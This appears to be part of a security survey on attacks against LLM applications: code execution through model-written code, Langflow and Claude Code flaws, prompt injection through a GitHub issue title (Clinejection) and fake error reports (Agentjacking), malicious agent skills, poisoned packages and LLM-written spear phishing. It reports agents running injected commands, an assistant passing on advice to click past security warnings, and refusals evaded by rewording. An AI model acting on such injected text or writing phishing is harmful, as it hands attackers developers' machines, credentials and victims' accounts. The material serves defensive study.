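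An attacker who can run code in an LLM application can also harm its other users. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, showed this on private copies of real applications. They altered one application's code so that it replied "I don't know!" instead of describing the user's data. They also showed how altered code could send the attacker the access key that each user entered. A prompt injection often affects only the conversation it appears in, but these changes affected everyone who used the application afterwards.

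An attacker can get an LLM application to run their code in three ways. Some applications run programs that the model writes, and the attacker gets the model to write a malicious one. Others have an ordinary flaw in the software around the model, which the attacker can exploit without using the model. If an agent has access to a command line, an attacker can get it to run their commands.

### Applications that run what the model writes

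Language models make mistakes in long calculations but are good at writing programs to do them. Many applications therefore ask the model for a program, run it and show the user the result. *Generative AI Models* (2024) gives the example of a website where a visitor describes a mathematical problem, the model writes code to solve it, and the website runs the code. An attacker can word the "problem" so that the model instead writes code to encrypt the site's database or return its contents, and the website runs that code too.

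LangChain, a popular library of ready-made parts for LLM applications, had several flaws of this kind in 2023. One part, PALChain, used a model to turn questions into Python programs and then ran them. Three others did the same for questions about tables of data. None of them checked the code first, and the flaws received severity scores of 9.8 out of 10. A developer who built a public website on one of these parts inherited the flaw without writing any dangerous code. In another flaw from that year, LangChain ran code contained in a saved prompt file when it loaded the file, so an attack did not need a model.

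Liu and colleagues looked for such flaws systematically. Python has functions that run any text they receive as code. The team's tool, LLMSmith, traced calls backwards from these functions until it reached one that application developers use directly. At each step it used a simple text search to select which files to analyse. An existing tool for mapping calls, run on all 1,600 of LangChain's files at once, had produced nothing after 24 hours. LLMSmith found 51 call paths in 11 frameworks in under a minute, and the team then checked them by hand. An attacker could use 44 of them to run arbitrary code.

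The search revealed 20 vulnerabilities, of which 19 allowed code execution and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the 20.

The team then tried to exploit 51 live applications, 24 with public source code and 27 without. A model can make up a plausible result without running code, so the team first tested which applications really ran it. It asked for answers that a model cannot work out unaided, such as the hash of a random string (a fixed-length value computed from the string), and 20 applications passed. It then asked for harmless system commands to be run, and reworded the request if the application did not comply.

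The attacks succeeded on 17 applications, 16 through code execution and one through SQL injection. The team gained lasting control of the server in 14 cases, and in four of these it also gained full administrator rights. These were research demonstrations, although the applications were open to the public.

The team picked applications that seemed likely to use the vulnerable parts, so the one-in-three figure is not an estimate for LLM applications in general. The success rate was 58% where the source code was public and 11% where it was not. With the source code, the team could confirm that a vulnerable part was present, whereas nine of the applications without public code turned out not to run code at all. A failed attack was also weak evidence of good security, because 13 of the 34 applications where the attacks failed were malfunctioning and only two had a protection against code execution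 that held. Those two ran the generated code in the visitor's own browser, where a malicious visitor could attack only their own computer.

Seven of the 16 applications ran the team's commands without any special wording. The other nine needed an extra step to get past either the model's instructions or restrictions on the code. PandasAI, a library that answers questions about tables, limited which functions and keywords the generated code could use. These limits failed repeatedly, including in 2023, when Liu's team got around them.

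In 2024 NVIDIA's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, got around PandasAI's filter again. According to NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, the filter allowed certain trusted libraries, but these had loaded other libraries that could run system commands. PandasAI's maintainers blocked the reported example in July 2024, and in November NVIDIA showed them more ways around the filter. The maintainers later added an option to run the code in an isolated container. They also added a language model that checks the code, but NVIDIA expects attackers to get around that too.

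In October 2025, NVIDIA's red team, which had assessed dozens of AI applications, listed running model-generated code without enough isolation among its most serious and recurring findings. It recommends having the model choose from a fixed list of permitted operations. This works for an application that only draws charts, for example, but one for general data analysis needs to write new code. For such applications, NVIDIA recommends a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach.

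### Langflow and the code it was meant to check

Langflow is an open-source program for building agents by connecting blocks on a screen. Users can write their own blocks in Python, and Langflow has a function that checks whether the code is valid. The function checked code by running it, and in versions before 1.3.0 it accepted code from anyone who could reach the server, without a login. An attacker could therefore run code on the server by submitting it for checking, without a model reading the request.

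This flaw is CVE-2025-3248. On 5 May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited in the wild, according to MITRE's *Langflow < 1.3.0 Unauthenticated RCE via /api/v1/validate/code* (2025). In the same record, CISA assesses that attackers can automate the attack and that it gives them total control of the software.

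Liu's team had reported a flaw in the same function in 2023. Another flaw in the function, CVE-2026-8481, became public in July 2026 with a severity of 9.9. Intruder's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026) reports that the function still ran whatever code it received, but now only for logged-in users. That requirement gave little protection on servers with Langflow's automatic login turned on, the default before version 1.5. According to a post that Intruder reproduces, these servers gave any visitor an administrator's login, which the visitor could use to reach the function. Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 34* (2026) reported in August that attackers were already exploiting the flaw together with automatic login.

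Langflow had other flaws that attackers used in 2026. The table lists the main ones alongside the two above.

| Flaw | What it allowed | Evidence of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Strangers could have the checking function run their code | On CISA's list from 5 May 2025 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Strangers could run code on the server without a sandbox | Attempts within about 20 hours of the announcement; on CISA's list from 25 March 2026 |
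| CVE-2026-9198 | Automatic login gave strangers access to the checking function | Exploited by August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33497 | Strangers could read any file Langflow could open | Requests from 275 internet addresses, 19–31 August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0768 | Strangers could run Python code remotely | Exploited by 1 September 2026 |

The March attacks show how little time users have to install a fix. Decoy servers run by the security company Sysdig recorded attempts from six internet addresses in the 48 hours after CVE-2026-33017 was announced, although a single operator was probably behind four of them. Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* reports that the first scans came about 20 hours after the announcement and the first exploitation within 21 hours. CISA gave US federal agencies until 8 April to install the fix, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow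 Flaw* (2026), by which time attackers had had three weeks to exploit the flaw.

The file-reading flaw does not run code by itself, but it exposes files, including the key that Langflow uses to sign logins. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) advises users to replace the key after updating, because an attacker who has already copied it could otherwise forge a login to the updated server, bypassing authentication and then authorisation.

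In late August, CrowdSec counted six other Langflow flaws on CISA's list. Days later, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks through CVE-2026-0768. In mid-October, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) described continuing attempts to exploit a critical flaw. Langflow servers attract attackers partly because someone who controls one may also be able to reach the data sources and model accounts connected to it.

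### Coding agents with flaws of their own

Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, normally asks before it runs a command. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), of the security company Check Point, describe how they made it run commands without asking. The commands came from settings files that programmers share along with a project's code, so the researchers did not have to persuade the model of anything.

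One such setting, called a hook, specifies a command to run automatically at a set point, such as formatting code after each edit. Check Point added a hook to a project that opened the calculator when Claude Code started. Claude Code displayed a prompt to confirm that the user trusted the project, with a notice that it might execute files "with your permission". When the researchers confirmed, the calculator opened immediately, without a request for permission to run the command. An attacker could have put any other command in the hook.

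Anthropic responded with a clearer warning, but Check Point then found a way to run a command before the user could answer it. Claude Code can connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and starts each tool with a command listed in the project. Another setting in the same project could approve these tools in advance. With that setting on, the calculator opened on top of the unanswered warning.

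A third flaw exposed the user's access key for Anthropic's service instead of running a command. A project could change the address to which Claude Code sent its requests. Each request contained the key, and Claude Code sent the first ones before the user had agreed to trust the project. With a stolen key, an attacker could read and alter files that the user's whole team had stored on the service. The service didn't let users download files they had uploaded, but Check Point got around this by having Claude make an identical copy, which could be downloaded.

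ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* rates the severity of the two flaws that ran commands at 8.7 each and the flaw that leaked a key at 5.3. The lower score may understate the damage, since Check Point notes that the key could expose a team's files, while running commands compromised one developer's machine. All three findings were research demonstrations. Anthropic fixed the flaws between August and December 2025, before Check Point published the details in February 2026.

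Microsoft's AutoJack demonstration combined a browsing agent with flaws in ordinary software. In June, Microsoft (2026) described how a web page could run programs through AutoGen Studio, its research prototype for building teams of agents. AutoGen Studio had a connection for starting MCP tools, and three faults made the connection dangerous:

- It accepted requests from the same computer, on the assumption that outside websites could not make them. According to Microsoft, that check stopped a page in a person's browser but not a page in a browser run by an agent on that computer.
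- The login system skipped this connection, because its designers expected the connection to check users itself. It never did, so turning on logins made no difference.
- The connection started any program named in the request, whether or not it was an MCP tool.

The researchers built an agent that summarises web pages and gave it the address of a malicious page. When the agent opened the page, a script on it contacted AutoGen Studio, and the calculator appeared on the desktop. The model only had to open the page. An attacker might use prompt injection to send an agent there, but a user's request for a summary is enough.

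AutoJack was a research demonstration. Microsoft never included the vulnerable connection in a packaged release, so the flaw affected only people who had built AutoGen Studio from the development code during a certain period. Cline, another coding agent, had a similar flaw that attackers could exploit without an agent doing the browsing. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package* (2026) describes a local server, used by Cline's command-line version, that did not check where connections came from. Any website a developer visited could connect to it, read the agent's messages and insert prompts into a running session, and the agent could then run the attacker's commands.

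### Clinejection: from an issue title to a software release

Cline's developers keep its open-source code on GitHub, where anyone can file an "issue" to report a bug or ask for a feature. In December 2025 they set up an agent, running on Claude, to read and respond to new issues. They gave it access to a command line and let any GitHub user trigger it.

In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026) explains how this could have put malicious software on the computers of Cline's users. The system copied each issue's title into the agent's instructions. Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message about a helper package the agent needed to install before continuing. Installing a package can run a script included in it, so Claude would run the attacker's code without reading it. In Khan's tests on a copy of Cline's project, Claude did this every time.

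The agent's job could not change Cline's code, and the only valuable secret it could access directly was a key for Anthropic's service. But it shared a cache, a store of files kept to speed up later jobs, with the job that published a test version of Cline each night. An attacker could push the genuine files out of the cache and replace them with altered ones. The nightly job would then load the altered files and run the attacker's code, which could read the credentials for publishing Cline. Those credentials also worked for the main releases, which had been installed about five million times.

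Khan reported this privately on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, and published the details on 9 February after getting no substantive reply. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company removed the agent within 30 minutes. It also tried to cancel the publishing credentials, but deleted the wrong one for npm, the service that distributes Cline's command-line version. The page it used to check its work showed no active credentials, although the exposed one still worked. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they held working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had cancelled them all.

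On 17 February someone used the remaining credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program on npm, where it stayed for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites the security company StepSecurity's count of roughly 4,000 downloads. The only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), considered the impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the script did not start its background service.

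Someone used a stolen credential against real users, and the evidence that they stole it through the issue-reading agent is strong but partly circumstantial. In its post-mortem, Cline gives this flaw as the cause. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to a particular GitHub issue with a prompt injection in its title. Khan found unusual failures in the nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February, and Khan's public tool for altering caches can cause failures of this kind. The dates suggest that an attacker had already broken in before Khan published anything. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker or explained why they installed a harmless program.

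Khan's tests were a research demonstration, but the February release was a real attack. Authorisation failed when a stranger's issue title led the agent to run commands. The attacker then had to compromise the integrity of the cache to steal the credential, which they used to compromise the integrity of Cline itself. Availability was unaffected only because the attacker chose a harmless script. They could as easily have chosen one that deleted files on several thousand developers' computers.

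### Agentjacking: instructions in an error report

Cline had let strangers start its agent, but in an attack called Agentjacking, the developer starts the agent and the attacker controls only something it reads. Many websites use a service called Sentry to collect reports of errors in their software. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* explains that websites send these reports with a key that is visible in their code. The key is public by design, since every visitor's browser needs it to report an error, but it also lets anyone submit a fake report.

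An attacker writes an error report that includes instructions for a supposed fix. When a developer asks a coding agent to deal with the error, the agent fetches the report through its connection to Sentry. If the agent treats the text as genuine advice, it runs the attacker's command with the developer's permissions. Security software on the computer is unlikely to block the command, because a program the developer trusts is running it as part of its usual work.

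Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports that 2,388 organisations were exposed and that more than 100 agents acted on the injected text. The count of agents is better evidence that the method works, because an exposed organisation had not necessarily been attacked. The Next Web adds that agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore it. A success rate cannot be calculated without knowing how many agents read a fake report and did nothing.

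Agentjacking is also hard to classify. VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* reports that Tenet marked its requests as security research and collected limited technical data rather than secrets. Those precautions, and the number of agents involved, suggest that Tenet's tests reached real organisations' systems. It is best described as a research demonstration run partly on real targets, with no known criminal use.

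### Whether these are old bugs under a new name

Most of this is arguably familiar, since programmers have long known not to run untrusted input as code or leave a powerful function accessible without a login. Khan similarly notes that the individual techniques used in Clinejection were all well documented, and Cline's post-mortem also describes only their combination as new.

The objection is right about attacks that would have worked even if the model had never followed an injected instruction. These include the attacks on Langflow, which do not involve a model, Check Point's attacks on Claude Code, and AutoJack when the user supplies the address of the page. Calling them AI attacks may even mislead the people who have to fix them, who need to add a login check or update the software rather than improve the model.

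Clinejection and Agentjacking both begin with a prompt injection, and both would have failed without an LLM agent. An ordinary program that sorted issues by keyword would not have installed a package because of an instruction in an issue's title, and an error report displayed on a screen has no effect until someone acts on it. The attackers got in through the agent and then relied mostly on old techniques.

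Applications that run generated code fall somewhere between the two. Running untrusted code is an old mistake that developers usually avoid by not running such code at all, but these applications are built to run it. Even a model that resisted injection perfectly might not help. The visitor to the mathematics website is a legitimate user, so a model that writes the code they ask for is working as intended unless the developer has forbidden that code. Liu and colleagues note that the attacks also require less skill than they used to, because the attacker can describe the harmful program in plain language and have the model write it.

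### Sandboxes and narrow credentials

A sandbox limits the damage an attacker's code can do once it runs. If a data-analysis website gives each visitor a separate sandbox, a malicious program can spoil one visitor's session but cannot reach other people's files or alter the application. The sandbox must not share anything that a more powerful program will later rely on. Cline's issue-reading agent ran in a temporary environment, but a shared cache let its files into the nightly release. AutoGPT, an early agent, ran all generated code in containers, but an attacker could still get out by overwriting a configuration file. NVIDIA's red team therefore considers it mandatory to block writes outside the agent's working folder.

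Restricting network access also helps. NVIDIA's red team reports in *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* that exploiting an agent was slower and harder when it could not open connections to arbitrary addresses. The testers had to send every step through the chat, and the agent sometimes began to refuse. But they could often still get the agent to gradually reveal passwords and keys stored in its environment.

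NVIDIA recommends giving an agent only short-lived credentials that cover a single task, and cancelling them when the task ends. If Cline's nightly job had published under a separate name with its own credential, as Khan suggested, a thief could have altered only the test version. Cline has since replaced its permanent npm credential with a system that authorises publishing from a particular job on GitHub. An attacker can no longer steal a credential one week and use it the next, but one who controlled the release job might still be able to publish.

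Cline also removed the issue-reading agent and says any future automation of this kind will be read-only, with no shell (command-line) access. Its post-mortem describes the old arrangement as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Without that access, a misleading title might still lead an agent to write a foolish reply to a bug report, but it could not make the agent install anything.

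## Can installing an AI component let an attacker in?

The developers who installed the altered version of Cline in February 2026 got it from its usual source, under its usual name. Security engineers call this a supply-chain compromise, in which the victim installs something trusted that contains an attacker's code or instructions. The attacker does not need a flaw in the victim's systems, because the victim runs the component with their own permissions. The system usually loses integrity first, since the component changes what it does without its owner's consent, and a loss of confidentiality tends to follow.

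Like other software, LLM applications depend on code packages. They also use trained model files and add-ons written partly in plain English. Sometimes an agent, rather than a person, picks the component.

### LiteLLM and the scanner that leaked its credentials

LiteLLM is an open-source library that connects programs to models from many companies. Developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions there, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

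The attackers got in through Trivy, a scanner that LiteLLM's system for testing and publishing releases used to look for security problems. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to 19 March, when attackers compromised Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explain that their system fetched Trivy without specifying a version, so it picked up the altered one. Every step ran in one shared environment, which also held the permanent credentials for publishing releases. The scanner did not need those credentials but could read them, and the attackers used them to upload packages directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub never changed, so a developer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong.

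According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the altered versions collected cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and environment variables, where programs often keep access keys. They sent this data to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.7 hid the malicious code in LiteLLM's server component. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the theft could begin even if no program used LiteLLM.

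LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts it at 2 hours 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads. The longer time fits the download count better, because at the usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, 40 minutes would produce only 68,000 installs across all versions. The number of victims is probably well below 119,000, though, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

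The attack reached people whose software automatically installed the newest version of LiteLLM. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installs work this way. Some people had LiteLLM only because another package, such as an agent framework, had installed it. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because the image specifies exact versions.

This was a real attack, and its best-known victim is Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to produce training data for companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. The hacking group Lapsus$ had already claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data from Mercor. According to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), the data included source code, a user database, video interviews and passports. The intruders reportedly got in with a stolen credential for Mercor's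 private network, the sort of secret the altered package collected. However, TechInformed reports that Mercor declined to say whether the Lapsus$ claims were related to this attack or whether anyone had taken data.

The attack compromised integrity and confidentiality in turn. The attackers altered Trivy, stole LiteLLM's credentials, altered LiteLLM, and then stole its users' credentials. Those credentials could give access to further packages, and on 27 March the campaign reached telnyx, another package on PyPI. The attack affected availability only by accident. Trend Micro reports that a bug made the malware start endless copies of itself and crash a machine, which is how people noticed it.

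PyPI suggests that developers set their tools to ignore releases less than about three days old. This setting would have blocked the altered versions of both packages, which PyPI quarantined within four hours. But it also delays security fixes and relies on someone else to examine each new release during the wait.

### Malicious skills for OpenClaw

A skill is an add-on that gives an agent written instructions for a task, often with scripts. The agent loads the instructions into its context and gives them roughly the authority of a user's prompt, so a malicious skill is a prompt injection that the user has installed. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that such a skill needs no conventional exploit because it can act through accounts where the agent is already logged in.

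OpenClaw, the agent that the altered version of Cline installed, became hugely popular in early 2026, as did ClawHub, its public registry of skills. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* reports that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first week of February were malicious. These were attacks in the wild, and more than half of the malicious skills posed as cryptocurrency tools. At least three installed AMOS, a known program that steals passwords and other data from Macs. Another claimed to back up files but sent the user's private keys to an attacker. The user had agreed to install a useful tool, so integrity failed when the agent began to serve the skill's author, and confidentiality failed when the attacker received the keys.

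Other counts are lower than that of Bitdefender, which sells security software. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined an April snapshot of ClawHub and cites earlier counts by the security firms Koi Security and Snyk. *MalSkills* (2026) covered seven registries, and *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites another large survey.

| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
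| Koi Security | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |
| *MalSkills* | about 150,000 | 400 | 0.3% |
| Survey cited in *SKILLLITE* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.2% |

Much of the difference on ClawHub comes from the registry's growth. Two accounts had published 552 of the 627 skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed as malicious, and both accounts appear in Bitdefender's findings. Those 552 skills alone would make up 19% of a registry the size of the one Koi audited. Bitdefender's figure is therefore believable for that week, but it reflects a burst of uploads to a small registry, so it is a poor guide to the risk of a skill chosen later. By 15 July, all the malicious skills from the two accounts had disappeared from ClawHub. The lower figures may be underestimates, since Zhao's team and *MalSkills* checked by hand only the skills that their own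 tools had flagged.

### Why a clean scan does not settle the matter

Registries now scan the skills they list. *MalSkills* still found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that claim to run security checks.

Malicious skills are hard to detect partly because the instructions and the code may each look harmless alone. Zhao and colleagues describe a skill for editing PowerPoint files that requires the agent to run a backup script at the end. The instruction sounds routine, and many legitimate scripts upload files. Reading both shows that the script sends each edited presentation to a stranger's server. The names of the skill's source and server suggest that researchers made it as a test.

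Scanners also disagree. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, compared three scanners on 61,990 ClawHub skills and found conflicting verdicts on 38% of them. Two reviewers then judged a sample of 180 skills by hand. The best scanner had caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention, and the worst had caught 22%. The reviewers would also have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged, but they were looking for anything that deserved a human check, so these were not necessarily attacks. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills and found only 33 that all five flagged.

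Even a perfect scanner could check only the files it receives. The Hacker News (2026) describes how the security firm AIR exploited this with a skill that was supposed to build web pages using Google's design tool Stitch. AIR got the skill into a popular marketplace, with about 36,000 stars on GitHub, and advertised it on Instagram. The skill contained an instruction to follow the setup steps on a web page that AIR controlled. At first the page led to Google's own documentation, and every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe. After many people had installed it, AIR changed the page to instruct agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address.

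AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents this way. Nobody has confirmed the figure, and AIR was launching its own skill marketplace. The evidence for the method is stronger, because the security firm Trail of Bits had got past several of the same scanners three weeks earlier, and criminals have also submitted clean skills while keeping their harmful code on outside sites. AIR's test was a research demonstration on real people who did not know they were taking part.

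The skill's own files never changed. Integrity failed when AIR changed the page the skill sent the agent to, after the scanners had run. Specifying an exact version protected LiteLLM's container users, but it would not have helped here, because the same version of the skill would have sent the agent to the changed page.

### Repositories that agents find by themselves

AIR needed an advertisement to attract users, but an agent looking for a new tool may find a malicious one without any advertising. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes a criminal campaign, FakeGit, with about 7,600 malicious repositories (project pages) on GitHub. Most had nothing to do with agents. About 1,400 had an AI theme, and just over 800 posed as skills or as MCP servers, which give agents access to tools. The attackers copied real projects, and in one case they copied a real developer's profile and added one character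 to the name. The instructions on each page led to a ZIP file containing malware that steals passwords and active login sessions.

Island, which sells a browser for companies, asked three assistants to find free add-ons without giving them a link. Gemini and ChatGPT both ranked the same malicious repository first, a supposed connector to Walmart's data. Claude Code recommended a genuine skill but offered a malicious one as an alternative, and repeated the malicious skill's instruction to click past any security warning. In other runs, Claude noticed the skill's suspicious contents and refused to recommend it.

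None of the assistants installed anything in these tests. They passed the attacker's instructions to a user, who would still have had to follow them. The requests also closely matched the names of the two repositories, so the tests show that agents can find such pages but not how often they would. The attack first compromises the integrity of the assistant's answer, which presents malware as a normal tool, and then the integrity of the computer of anyone who follows the advice.

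Island also counted more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of the repositories. This is weak evidence of the number of victims, because a download does not show that anyone ran the file.

### Package names that a model invented

Models that write code sometimes generate instructions to install a package that does not exist. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers the made-up name and waits for someone to install the package. This can work because models tend to produce the same made-up names repeatedly, and because people and agents copy each other's instructions.

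In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, which also sells security software, registered one such name, react-codeshift, on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. According to an article reposted on longform.social, a model had made up the name, and it had spread to 237 GitHub repositories. Eriksen claimed it before an attacker did, so this was a research demonstration with no known victims.

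The same article describes a real campaign that used a related trick. The attackers published malicious packages under names they chose themselves and wrote convincing documentation so that coding agents would recommend them. Outdated references in llms.txt files, which websites publish to guide AI models, create a similar opening. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found unclaimed references in these files on 120 domains. An attacker could claim what a reference points to and wait for an agent to follow it.

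In slopsquatting, the attacker compromises a project's integrity by getting their own package installed, without altering any genuine package. Recording exact versions does not protect the first installation, because the record would preserve the attacker's package as the correct one.

### Model files that run code

Loading a trained model can run an attacker's program if the file was saved with pickle, a format built into Python that many developers have used for models. A file holding only the model's weights, the numbers that make up most of it, should be harmless. But pickle stores an object as a series of steps for rebuilding it, and loading the file carries them out. A step can call almost any function on the computer, so an attacker can add one that starts their own program before the user has asked the model anything. LangChain's saved prompt files had a similar weakness.

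Safetensors, a newer format, contains no rebuilding steps. The file begins with the name, size and type of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, which the loading program copies into memory. For files in the older format, PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, has by default allowed only a limited set of rebuilding steps since version 2.6, released in 2025. That protection depends on the loader enforcing the limit correctly, and a flaw in earlier versions let a malicious file get around it.

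A safer format protects the computer from the file, but it doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the model. An attacker can train a model to behave normally until it meets a particular phrase, and safetensors will store its weights like any others. Zhao and colleagues cite BadSkill, a research demonstration that put such a model inside an agent skill. Some models also come with separate Python code that the user must run to load them, which can do anything an ordinary program can. Both attacks compromise integrity first. Altered weights affect only the model's output unless an agent acts on it, while malicious code puts the whole computer at risk.

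## Do language models make phishing more effective?

Phishing tricks people into giving up passwords, money or access. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one target, which can take a person half an hour. Language models can now tailor a message for a few cents. In experiments, tailored emails written by models get more clicks than generic phishing, but no more than emails written by a skilled person. Nobody has measured how much more criminals have stolen as a result.

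### What phishing breaks

A phishing email usually defeats authentication first. The victim types a password into a copy of a login page, the attacker enters it on the real one, and the service logs the attacker in as the victim. Authorisation fails next, because the service carries out requests from someone with no right to make them, even though it applies its access rules correctly. Confidentiality, integrity or availability can then fail, depending on what the attacker does with the account.

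Some phishing attacks do not need the victim's password. KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026* quotes Microsoft's account of a campaign in the wild that reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours on 1 June 2026. Some of the emails posed as the company's chief executive and asked staff to redirect salary payments. An employee who complied would have used their own legitimate access to alter the payroll. Authentication still fails first, but here the employee fails to verify who is asking and then acts as a confused deputy.

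### Where a model saves work

Language models help much more with some stages of a phishing campaign than with others. A campaign has roughly six stages: choosing targets, researching them, writing the email, keeping up a conversation, building a fake site and delivering the message.

Language models make it worthwhile for attackers to send tailored emails to more people. An attacker who needs half an hour to write each email will save the effort for people with valuable access. If a model can write them for a few cents each, the attacker can email everyone in a staff directory. Models help little with finding targets, because attackers can already collect addresses with ordinary software.

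Researching the target takes the most time when spear phishing is done by hand. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) timed themselves on four targets. They needed about 23 minutes per person to gather public information and another 10 to write the email. Their automated tool, which used GPT-4o to search the web, did both for about four cents. Its profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of people and described the wrong person in 4% of cases. The models never refused a research request.

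Most models refused to write a "phishing email", but asking for an "email" got around most of these refusals. This is hard to fix because a phishing email and a genuine invitation can have the same wording and differ only in the sender's intentions. A model can also word every copy differently, which defeats filters that look for known text.

Heiding and Lermen (2025) point out in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* that models also let attackers write in languages they do not speak and keep up a believable conversation for days or weeks. Reuters journalists who worked with Heiding and Lermen documented people who were abducted to scam factories in Southeast Asia and forced to use language models on their targets. Models may help fraud most by keeping up conversations, but the main experiments tested only emails with a link to click.

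Researchers have also used ChatGPT to copy websites and write code that captures passwords, but criminals could already rent tools that do this. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) describes Tycoon2FA, a subscription service that generated tens of millions of phishing emails. Such services can defeat a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, by relaying the victim's login to the real site and keeping the logged-in session.

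Language models help least with getting phishing emails delivered. Spam filters block domains that send too many messages, so an attacker has to keep buying new ones, which Heiding and colleagues estimate costs about one cent per email. The sender's address was also the most common reason their participants became suspicious, and better writing does not change it.

### The 2024 experiment

Heiding and colleagues tested their tool on 101 people, recruited through flyers and email lists at universities. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work, and expected to receive targeted marketing emails in return for a five-dollar gift card or donation. They did not know that the emails imitated phishing or that the researchers were tracking clicks. The team assigned them at random to four groups:

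- The control group received a generic message based on spam from the researchers' own inboxes, which the team had toned down until mail programs accepted it. It mentioned a research seminar, and 12% clicked.
- The second group received an email by human experts, inviting students of any subject to join a research project. Everyone in the group got the same text, and 54% clicked.
- The third group received individual emails that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written from the tool's profiles, without human help, and 54% clicked.
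- The fourth group received emails made in the same way, but a person could correct them before they went out, and 56% clicked.

These percentages correspond to three clicks in the control group and 13 or 14 in each of the others. This is good evidence that the tailored emails worked better than this particular spam email, but weak evidence that the model matched the experts, because with about 25 people per group, the true click rates could differ by more than 20 percentage points. The experts also had an easy task, since one invitation suited everybody in a group drawn from universities. The same invitation would probably do worse with a more varied group.

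Only 60 of the 101 people claimed the gift card within a week or clicked a link. Some of the others may never have seen the email, so the click rates among people who read it were probably higher. A later journal article, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same 101 people and the same click rates, so it does not independently confirm the result.

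### Later trials

Heiding and Lermen then worked with Reuters to test chatbot-written emails on 108 older volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study about emails, and each received one to three messages. Twelve people (11%) clicked a link. Counted by email, the rate was 12 in 268, or about 4%.

Emails from Meta's models got eight of the clicks, Grok's three and Claude's one, while those from DeepSeek and GPT got none. The emails used different templates and the numbers are small, so the results don't show which chatbot is the most persuasive. The test shows that chatbot emails can deceive some older people. No group received emails written by people, so it doesn't show whether chatbot emails deceive them more often than ordinary phishing does.

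In a much larger trial, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. The trial was part of the university's compulsory phishing training, so staff could not opt out, but they had received a warning and training material a week before the first emails. The university exempted the emails from its spam filter.

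The attack started with only email addresses. Software searched the web for each address and downloaded the first five results. Small open models then extracted the information about that person, wrote a profile, chose a plausible sender and composed an email, typically about a conference, a seminar or a collaboration. For comparison, a senior researcher who specialises in phishing wrote to 100 people by hand, with five minutes to research each person and two minutes to write each email.

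The table gives the click rates from both experiments, counting only delivered emails for the German trial.

| Type of email | Heiding and colleagues, 101 volunteers | Czybik and colleagues, 7,741 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, by a person | 12% | 4.1% |
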